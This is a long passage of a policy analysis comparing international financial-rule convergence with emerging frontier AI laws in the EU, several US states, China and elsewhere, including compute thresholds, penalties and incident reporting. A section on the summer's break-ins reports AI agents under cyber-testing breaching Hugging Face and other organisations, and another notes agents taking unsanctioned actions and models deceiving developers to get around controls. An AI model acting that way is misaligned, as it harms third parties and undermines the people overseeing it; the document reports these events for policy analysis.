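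### How far did each case converge?

The table shows this evidence alongside the history of each case. The entries are judgements, because no study has measured all the cases on one scale. The dates run from the first major agreement or law to the point where most of the convergence had happened or progress had stalled.

| Case | Text | Enforcement | Result | Main mechanism | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
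| Bank capital, Basel I | High: 92% of 129 countries reported risk weights | Uneven | G10 banks exceeded the minimum | Market pressure from the main centres | 6 years (1988–1994) |
| Bank capital, last part of Basel III | Partial: versions differ, most on trading | Too early | Too early | Negotiation, then waiting for others | 9 years so far (from 2017) |
| Money laundering | High for criminal law, low for cash reporting | Weak, including in rich countries | Unknown | Political pressure through public lists | Over 30 years (from 1990) |
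| Tax reporting | High, except for the United States | Little measured | Large estimated fall in evasion | American penalty, then shared interest | 7 years (2010–2017) |
| Accounting | Two main groups | Uneven | Gains mainly where enforcement improved | Access to investors; the EU's choice | 10 years (2002–2012), then stalled |
| Derivatives | High | Little measured | Much more central clearing | G20 agreement and recognition | 16 years (2009–2025) |
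| Insurance capital | Partial: two methods | Too early | Too early | Negotiation and recognition | 11 years (2013–2024) |
| Insider trading | High: 87 of 103 countries | Low: 38 had prosecuted | Cheaper capital after a first prosecution | Unclear, probably copying | About 10 years (1990s) |

The two fastest international agreements, Basel I and tax reporting, both began with the United States acting alone or with one ally, and other countries stood to lose a lot in the American market if they stayed out. The slower agreements needed more governments to agree before anything happened. But there are only two fast cases, and the subjects also differ in difficulty. Passing account details to a foreign tax office is simpler than agreeing how to value what an insurer has promised to pay over twenty years.

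The choice of cases also makes convergence look more common than it is. In nearly all of them, governments or standard-setters thought a common rule was worth attempting. A table that included mortgage contracts, personal bankruptcy or consumer loan rules would have many more rows with little convergence, because hardly anyone has tried to harmonise these areas worldwide.

It is harder to work out what would have happened without the international standards. After the 2008 crisis, many governments wanted banks to hold more capital, and some would have required it without the Basel Committee. Morse could partly address this problem for money laundering by comparing countries on the FATF's list with similar countries that were not on it. No such comparison is possible for bank capital, because almost every country surveyed had adopted some version of the Basel rule by 1994.

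## Where do frontier AI rules agree and differ today?

Frontier AI rules are too new for researchers to measure their results, as they have done for bank rules. Most binding rules took effect in 2025 or later, and one important duty does not start until 2028, so for now a comparison has to rely on the texts. Three American states have nearly the same text. The EU and South Korea share parts of the states' approach, and most other countries have nothing similar.

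### Who counts as a frontier developer?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose models. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, several laws instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) × the tokens (pieces of words) it learns from. By this estimate, a company that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below California's 10²⁶. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns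 from the results of its own attempts. If the company used another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for these later stages, California's law would cover the model too.

A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate their compute before training starts. It is a less reliable measure of danger, because better methods let later models do more with the same compute. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions.

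Most of the duties in California's AI law apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed a threshold of $100 million, which would have exempted fewer companies.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until 2 August 2026.

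A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased models. The company publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, it also sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

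| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Published safety framework | Model testing | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (enforceable since August 2026) | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Under the code, full version to the regulator, summary published where needed | Required | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No compliance audit, but the code generally asks for outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
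| California (since January 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Yes | Developer chooses the tests and publishes a summary | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Yes | As in California | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois (enacted July 2026) | Much as in California | Yes | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every year from 2028 | Civil penalties |
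| South Korea (since January 2026) | Models from 10²⁶ FLOP that meet other criteria | No; results go to the ministry | Risk assessment over the model's whole life | No fixed deadline | No | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |
| China | Generative AI services open to the public | No | Security assessment before launch for services that could sway opinion | Hours for serious cyber incidents, under general rules | No | Fines or suspension under other laws |
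| Japan | AI businesses in general, which should cooperate with the government | No | No | None | No | None |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | No | By agreement with the AI Security Institute | None | No | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026, **voluntary**) | Six companies that signed | No legal duty | No legal duty | None in law | Promised | None |

The EU and California rules have similar wording in the table but differ greatly in what they require. The EU requires developers to test for and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can judge whether they have done enough. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and mainly makes developers explain what they do. A company with a weak framework complies as long as it follows that framework. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change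 and its reasons within 30 days. Basel II similarly let large banks use their own risk models, but those banks still had to meet a minimum capital ratio, whereas California has no equivalent minimum for safety.

The penalties differ even more. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A large company might still care about a California penalty because it could attract publicity or help someone suing the company.

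### How one text spread through three states

California's law turned the companies' own practice of publishing safety frameworks into a legal duty. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks describing which capabilities would make a model dangerous and how they would respond. The legislature found that such frameworks were an established industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

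The EU's code also calls for developers to have a safety framework with levels of risk and matching safeguards. California may have copied the EU, whose code came out two months before the governor signed SB 53, or both may have drawn on the same company policies. The Assembly committee attributed its own amendments to a California working group's report on frontier AI.

New York is a clearer case of borrowing. The first version of its RAISE Act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists that version's maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed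 to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The amended act, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the first version. Its finding that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" repeats California's almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Both laws define it as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

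Alignment weakened New York's law in some respects. The law lost its audit, and BillTrack50 lists maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules.

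Illinois modelled its law on California's and New York's and added an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law requires quarterly risk summaries, as California's does, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, like New York's (Cooley, 2026). From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

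Illinois later adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. New York may also bring it back, because a bill introduced there in May 2026 would require outside verification (reproduced in Smith Moses, 2026). An audit under the Illinois law should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but it would do less about a framework that is too lenient.

Some differences between the states' laws are smaller than lawyers' summaries suggest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns, with monthly updates, as an Illinois addition. California's law already requires one, though New York's has no whistleblower provisions.

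DLA Piper (2026) sees the three laws as an emerging national standard in practice, which seems right for transparency. A developer could use one framework in all three states, report every incident within 72 hours (24 if lives are in imminent danger), and hire an auditor for Illinois. This convergence came from copying and required no agreement between the states.

### Resistance in Washington

As of 2 December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The main dispute is over pre-emption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

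President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

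They may still have influenced the states. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill with thresholds like California's. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author plans to reintroduce it. In May, while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over a broader AI law in Colorado, the state replaced it with a milder one.

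The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states. The version that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would make the federal rule a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were seven days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would be too long. State laws would become more alike because they would share a minimum, but states could still set stricter rules, much as countries can under Basel.

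*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. But they lack the two thirds of seats needed to override a veto, so a strict bill would need Republican votes or Trump's signature.

The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditor commitment applies nationwide and resembles a requirement that only Illinois will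 impose.

### Different aims elsewhere

An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Some of these duties had been due to start in August 2026. The amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, so the rules of the EU and the American states still overlap most on the largest models and much less on everyday uses of AI.

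China regulates AI services mainly by the content they provide to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to remove and report illegal content. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. These rules are stricter than California's in that a company needs the authorities' consent before it launches. But a model that passes a test for forbidden political content could still be very good at helping someone attack a power station.

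Chinese officials are also concerned about frontier risks. A Chinese governance framework from September 2025 discusses loss of human control and misuse of AI in weapons, though it is guidance rather than law. China and the United States could agree on some dangers and still have very different laws, because China's rules also aim to protect the government's control over information, and the other governments do not share that aim.

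South Korea has adopted a compute threshold in binding law and requires developers to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the government, but its maximum fine would have little effect on a large developer. Japan's 2025 law lets the government investigate and advise companies but not fine them. Britain's AI Security Institute has perhaps the most experienced government testers, but it relies on developers to give them access voluntarily. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI.

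Where rules differ, recognition could let a company comply once. California's law allows this in a limited form. The state can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, even if it doesn't require a report to California. The clause doesn't cover rules from the EU or any other foreign government.

### What the international bodies can do

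Government testing bodies have cooperated since November 2024 through an international network of AI safety institutes. It started with the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. China is not a member. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, which could help them agree on what a test result means. The network cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

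Under the G7's reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, the OECD asks companies to describe how they manage AI risks and publishes their answers. The framework is soft law and the OECD doesn't check the answers, which makes it much weaker than the FATF's country reviews.

The United Nations (UN) has the broadest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue in which governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Countries with no frontier developers can take part in both, but neither can make rules or inspect anyone.

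The United States and China have started a separate dialogue. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to set up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

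On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from it. He mentioned sharing practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, and warned that American and Chinese approaches would "not always converge" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account includes a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules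 that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted AI chips through data centres abroad. The two governments are discussing safety while one tries to slow the other's progress. An alert channel can still work under these conditions, since each side benefits from hearing about an accident that might affect it. Sharing details of how to test the most advanced models will probably be harder. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

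### What changed after the summer's break-ins?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had been testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

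The companies acted first, with OpenAI pausing some training for two weeks and Anthropic halting its external cyber tests. The voluntary accord and the US-China alert channel followed in September. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

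The incidents probably sped up some of these steps, but they did not cause the state laws. Pritzker signed the Illinois act five days before the Hugging Face attack began. The FRONTIER Act appeared only a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so Obernolte and Trahan had probably written most of it already.

It is also unclear whether the state laws would require a developer to report a similar attack. Under California's law, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, but the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that harmed nobody would be reportable only if the agents had deceived their developer in this way.

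The EU's code comes closer to covering such a case, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But it is less clear how that applies to a model not yet on the EU market. The deadlines of 72 hours, five days and 15 days therefore matter less than they seem to, because each law also has to define which incidents trigger its deadline.

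## Which conditions for financial convergence hold for frontier AI?

Simmons argues that the way a financial rule spreads depends on how much other countries gain by copying it and how much they harm the country that first adopted it if they don't. Both vary so much between AI rules that no single financial case can represent AI regulation as a whole. Simmons wrote only about finance, so the placements below are inferences from her cases and current AI laws, and some are debatable.

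### Five kinds of AI rule

In the condition r + p > 1, the 1 represents what a country gains by staying lax while others are strict. This gain is close to zero for some AI rules and could be very large for others.

A country that doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework attracts hardly any extra business, because the leading developers already publish one. But it also has little reason to copy the rule, since officials in Nairobi can read whatever California makes a developer publish. The incentive to adopt matching rules comes mostly from companies, which would rather write one document than several. Accounting is the closest financial case, so the duty is likely to spread as countries copy one another, with at most a weak international body to keep the formats similar.

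Incident reports matter more to other countries, because an accident at one developer could soon happen at another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten test runs. Any government planning similar tests would want the details. But a country that shares its reports may embarrass its own companies, and it only benefits if others share theirs. Securities regulators had the same problem and solved much of it through bilateral agreements. The alert channel between the United States and China is also bilateral.

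Outside testing before release looks rather like bank capital. A buyer can't easily see whether a model is dangerous, just as a bank's trading partner can't see how sound the bank is, and a respected test could reassure both. But the trading partner loses its own money if the bank fails, whereas a shop that uses a model to answer customers' questions loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Buyers will therefore pay for reliability more readily than for the safety of other people. And if testing takes six weeks while rivals release new models every few months, a country that doesn't require it gives its developers a real advantage. Outside testing therefore seems to fall between bank capital and money laundering. An international body could begin by spreading test methods, but would probably have to press some holdouts later.

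A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers want to protect them, but not as much as everyone else would like. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $9 billion, and a $50 million security upgrade would cut the chance of theft by 2 percentage points. The upgrade would save the developer $20 million on average, which is less than its price, but it would save everyone together $200 million. Allied governments therefore have good reason to agree on a common security standard, much as the main financial centres did on bank capital. Rival governments don't, because each may be the thief the other is worried about. A strict standard would also stop developers from giving their weights away, which some countries' developers do to win users.

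Limits on the pace or scale of training would be the hardest rules to harmonise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that national rules may one day require approval before a large training run, audits of data centres and independent evaluation throughout training. A country that accepted such limits alone would fall behind. As more countries accepted them, the rest would gain more by refusing, just as the remaining havens for secret money gained when others closed.

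| Rule | Does copying pay? | Harm from lax rules abroad | Closest financial case | Predicted institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Slightly, by saving companies paperwork | Low | Accounting | Weak; keeps formats similar |
| Incident reports | If others reciprocate | Moderate | Information sharing between securities regulators | Agreements between pairs, perhaps a common form |
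| Outside testing before release | Partly | High | Between bank capital and money laundering | Spreads methods, then presses holdouts |
| Security of model weights | Up to the developer's own losses | High | Bank capital, among allies only | A group of allies with a shared standard |
| Limits on training | No | High | Money laundering | Monitors countries and coordinates punishment |

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for coordination on the pace of AI progress. Money-laundering rules are an imperfect precedent for limits on AI training, because the United States had already made laundering a crime when it began pressing other countries to do so, whereas neither the United States nor China limits its own developers' training. The game between bank regulators over Basel III may be a better guide. Even if both governments came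 to prefer a joint limit, each would delay adopting it until it thought the other more likely than not to comply.

### Does the strictest market set the rule?

A government can also influence foreign companies without persuading any other government. In *Exporting Standards*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014) sets out five conditions for this, the European version of which she calls the Brussels effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, regulators able to enforce its rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. Whatever it regulates must be unable to move to another jurisdiction, and companies must find it impossible or unprofitable to treat each market differently. When these conditions hold, a company follows the strict rule everywhere, even where no law requires it.

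Bradford thought finance mostly escaped the Brussels effect because capital can leave. Traders could avoid an EU tax on financial transactions by moving their business to another continent, but European shoppers would stay in Europe however strict its food rules became. The financial record supports her only in part. FATCA spread quickly even though capital is mobile, because the banks it covered needed to keep their American investments. This suggests that one jurisdiction can regulate mobile businesses if leaving its market would be expensive enough.

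Frontier AI is tied to a place in some ways, as shoppers are, and mobile in others, as capital is. People and companies that use AI in Europe are unlikely to move to get a better model, and the EU's duties apply to any model offered there, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its laboratory to Texas or Dubai. But it could avoid a European limit on training by training elsewhere. Bradford's argument therefore suggests that the EU has much more influence over the models that companies sell than over those they build for their own use.

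Whether a company applies the EU's rule elsewhere depends on what a second version would cost. Suppose following the rule outside Europe costs $30 million a year. If the rule only requires documents, the company can prepare them for Europe alone for perhaps $1 million extra, so it probably will. If the rule changes how the model behaves, a second version might need $100 million of separate training and testing, so one strict version worldwide would be cheaper.

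While the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) expected parts of the act to change products outside Europe, especially where a developer would otherwise have to split a product early in its development and maintain two sets of technology. It considered this likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. It also suggested that general-purpose models, which it called foundation models, might be affected, because developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. Brookings' *The EU AI Act Will Have Global Impact* accepted that the act would influence systems and laws abroad but expected only a limited Brussels effect.

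It is still hard to say who was right. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were the main subject of the 2022 forecast, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In a disagreement that Schwab and colleagues describe, one side argues that a developer can sell the same general-purpose model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation. The other points out that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

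Both could be right about different measures. A developer can easily prepare a risk report for one regulator or switch on a content filter in one country. But it can't protect a model's weights in Europe alone, because a thief needs only one copy and can steal it from wherever it is stored. If the EU's security rules cover a model sold in the EU, they should in practice also protect its users in Asia.

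When companies can separate markets, a law in one market may protect people there much more than people elsewhere, as European privacy law shows. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) examined 525 popular websites from several countries. Visits from Germany and Spain triggered about half as many connections to tracking companies as visits from outside the EU. Only 28 percent of the sites showed cookie banners in every country, and many others showed them mainly in the EU. Websites can easily treat visitors differently because they know roughly where each one is. AI companies also know roughly where their users are, so they could do the same.

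Governments have not copied the AI Act as widely as they copied the EU's privacy law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as the exception and finds similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. South Korea's law shares some of the EU's approach, so the AI Act's influence is probably wider than the number of close copies suggests. Siegmann and Anderljung also suggested that California's AI rules might influence American federal law. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same as California's, which suggests that California has influenced federal legislation more than the AI Act has.

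### Could AI companies move to lighter rules?

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the sequence of decisions that governments and companies make when national AI rules differ. A government first decides whether to regulate, and each company then decides whether to comply or evade. If companies evade, the government can tolerate this or extend its enforcement abroad. Companies may then leave the market. Meta and Apple have already delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

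Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes when many governments make these decisions: separate national rules that companies can tolerate, international harmonisation, one power's rules spreading everywhere, or a breakup into separate national markets. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for strategic matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where it saves a lot of money. Groups of allies might harmonise their rules with each other. They consider a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term.

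They reached this view while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban has since failed and three states have passed frontier AI laws, so the United States is less of a refuge from regulation than it looked in mid-2025. Their broader forecast still fits the disputes over chips and the different aims of Chinese and Western rules.

UNU's *AI Governance Arbitrage* also warns that developers may avoid jurisdictions whose safety audits they find burdensome. They can do this without moving their whole business. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes companies operating from permissive countries and reaching stricter ones through intermediaries. For example, a European app could send its users' questions to a model whose developer has no office in the EU. The regulator could still act against the app's owner, but the owner may know very little about how the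 developer tested the model.

These arguments are about what companies could do, and there is no evidence here on AI comparable to Houston and colleagues' bank data. They found that lax rules attracted business but mattered less than secure legal rights for lenders. Something similar seems likely for AI, because a frontier developer needs electricity, chips, skilled staff and investors, and few countries offer all of these. A developer might choose between two good sites on the basis of lighter rules, but probably wouldn't move to a bad site for them.

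A large country with light rules can also pressure stricter countries even if no company moves. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders calling for a pause in the AI Act while the United States was loosening its federal rules. The EU later postponed only its high-risk duties. Fear of American competition can't fully explain that choice, because developers of general-purpose models compete more directly with American companies than most makers of high-risk systems do.

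### Chips, computing power and customers

The United States could press foreign banks because nearly all of them needed dollars. Payments also happen every day, so losing access to dollars hurts a bank immediately, and foreign banks could make their own decisions about risky customers. For AI, there are three possible substitutes for dollar access as a source of pressure, and each has some of these features.

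American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Developers need these chips as much as banks need dollars, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. But chips a developer already owns keep working for years after sales stop, whereas banks need to make dollar payments every day. The United States also needs the Netherlands and Taiwan to cooperate for the restrictions to work. And restrictions encourage China to make its own chips, much as officials feared the Kerry Amendment would encourage foreign payment systems.

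Cloud computing is more like a correspondent account, because a cloud company rents out chips by the hour and can stop serving a customer the same day. It could also ask for a safety framework before accepting a large training job, as a correspondent bank asks how its client checks depositors. Most of the biggest providers are American. However, some frontier developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as a cloud provider, so cutting off access or setting conditions on it works better on smaller developers than on the leading ones.

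Europe's main leverage is access to its customers. A developer that earns $1 billion a year in the EU will comply with a rule costing $100 million rather than leave, but one with almost no European business can ignore the rule. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recycling old cars, which changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did but had little effect on American manufacturers because the American companies sold hardly any cars in Europe. Chinese AI developers that sell mainly at home are in the same position as the American carmakers.

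With FATCA, the United States both wanted the rule and controlled access to a market that everyone needed. No government is in that position for frontier AI. The EU has the strictest binding rules for frontier models, but its leverage comes mostly from access to its customers. The United States has much more control over chips and cloud computing but no comparable national rule to enforce with it. It has used chip controls to slow China down, and Chinese developers can't regain access by publishing a safety framework. To use this control to spread a safety rule, the United States would have to offer access to those that complied.

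### How AI differs from finance

Simmons's framework starts from one dominant centre, but frontier AI has two rival powers. The best reply is Bradford's argument, against Drezner, that business can converge on one rule even if the great powers disagree, because companies selling to both will follow the stricter one. If each power is stricter on different points, she expects companies to combine the stricter parts of both sets of rules. This argument works reasonably well between Europe and the United States, but it helps much less with China because the leading American developers don't offer their models there. Bradford herself wrote in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) that an equivalent Beijing effect would depend on China truly opening its markets.

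AI also has military value. A government might accept higher capital requirements for its banks, but it is unlikely to let foreigners slow down a technology its army may need. Governments could exclude military uses from an agreement, as the EU's AI Act does. That would probably be enough for them to agree on incident reports or tests of commercial models. It would do little to help them agree on limits on training, because the same training run can produce a model for both offices and armies, and an inspector may not be able to tell the intended use.

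No measure of AI safety resembles the capital ratio. Basel I set a minimum ratio of 8 percent, and regulators could compare the ratio across banks and countries. Training compute is the nearest equivalent, but it measures what went into a model rather than how dangerous it is. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an index of how fast capabilities are growing across the leading developers, combined with the results of dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks. It would work like the gap between lending and GDP, which regulators use under Basel III to decide when banks need extra capital. Officials would have to respond to it publicly but could use their judgement. The paper recommends this over a fixed threshold because companies can change their behaviour to stay just below one.

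The lack of a measure for frontier AI looks less serious given the history of the capital ratio. Countries agreed on the ratio while disagreeing about what counted as capital, and large banks later calculated very different requirements for the same hypothetical portfolio. An imperfect number can still help countries write similar laws. But the capital that banks held to meet the 8 percent requirement at least absorbed some losses, whereas reporting training compute does not in itself make anyone safer.

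AI regulators are also young. The Basel Committee had met for fourteen years before it issued the 1988 accord, and its members came from agencies with long experience of examining banks. The network of AI safety institutes is two years old. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, and found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI there have the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. A few capable institutes might still be enough to write a first standard, since Basel I began as an agreement between two central banks, but building the authority to enforce it would take much longer.

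Harm from AI may be irreversible. Financial regulators have learned mainly from crises, as when they revised the risk weights after 2008. If a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, no regulator can recall every copy, and the worst accidents could leave no chance to revise the rules. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the California and EU rules which found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. The summer's break-ins show that warnings can come before a disaster, so one response is to make developers report such events and learn from them. But irreversibility also strengthens Romano's warning about shared mistakes. If every country relies on the same test and the test misses a danger, no country will have a different rule that catches it.

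AI can advance a long way in the time it takes to implement a financial agreement. When the Basel Committee agreed its final package in December 2017, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model. Nine years later, the United States still has no final rule to implement the package. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimates rose from less than 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, an increase of more than 240 times in roughly three years. The tasks mostly involve software, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so they are only a rough guide to progress and do not measure danger. The EU twice delayed its trading rules by a year, and a delay of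 that length would matter far more in AI.

Copying can be much faster than negotiation. Illinois adopted its frontier AI law about nine months after California did, borrowing much of the text. UNU adds that a safety protocol at one major developer can influence others sooner than a treaty could. Convergence through copying might keep up with the technology for a while, at least for rules that companies don't strongly oppose. Training inspectors and testing a model properly will take longer than copying the rules.

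### What could make AI easier

Few companies can train a frontier model, and according to Schwab and colleagues, the most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China. Those two governments could therefore regulate most of the industry without waiting for other countries, whereas the FATF needs nearly every country to supervise its own banks. Having fewer parties makes negotiation simpler, but an agreement on training limits would achieve little if either government refused to join.

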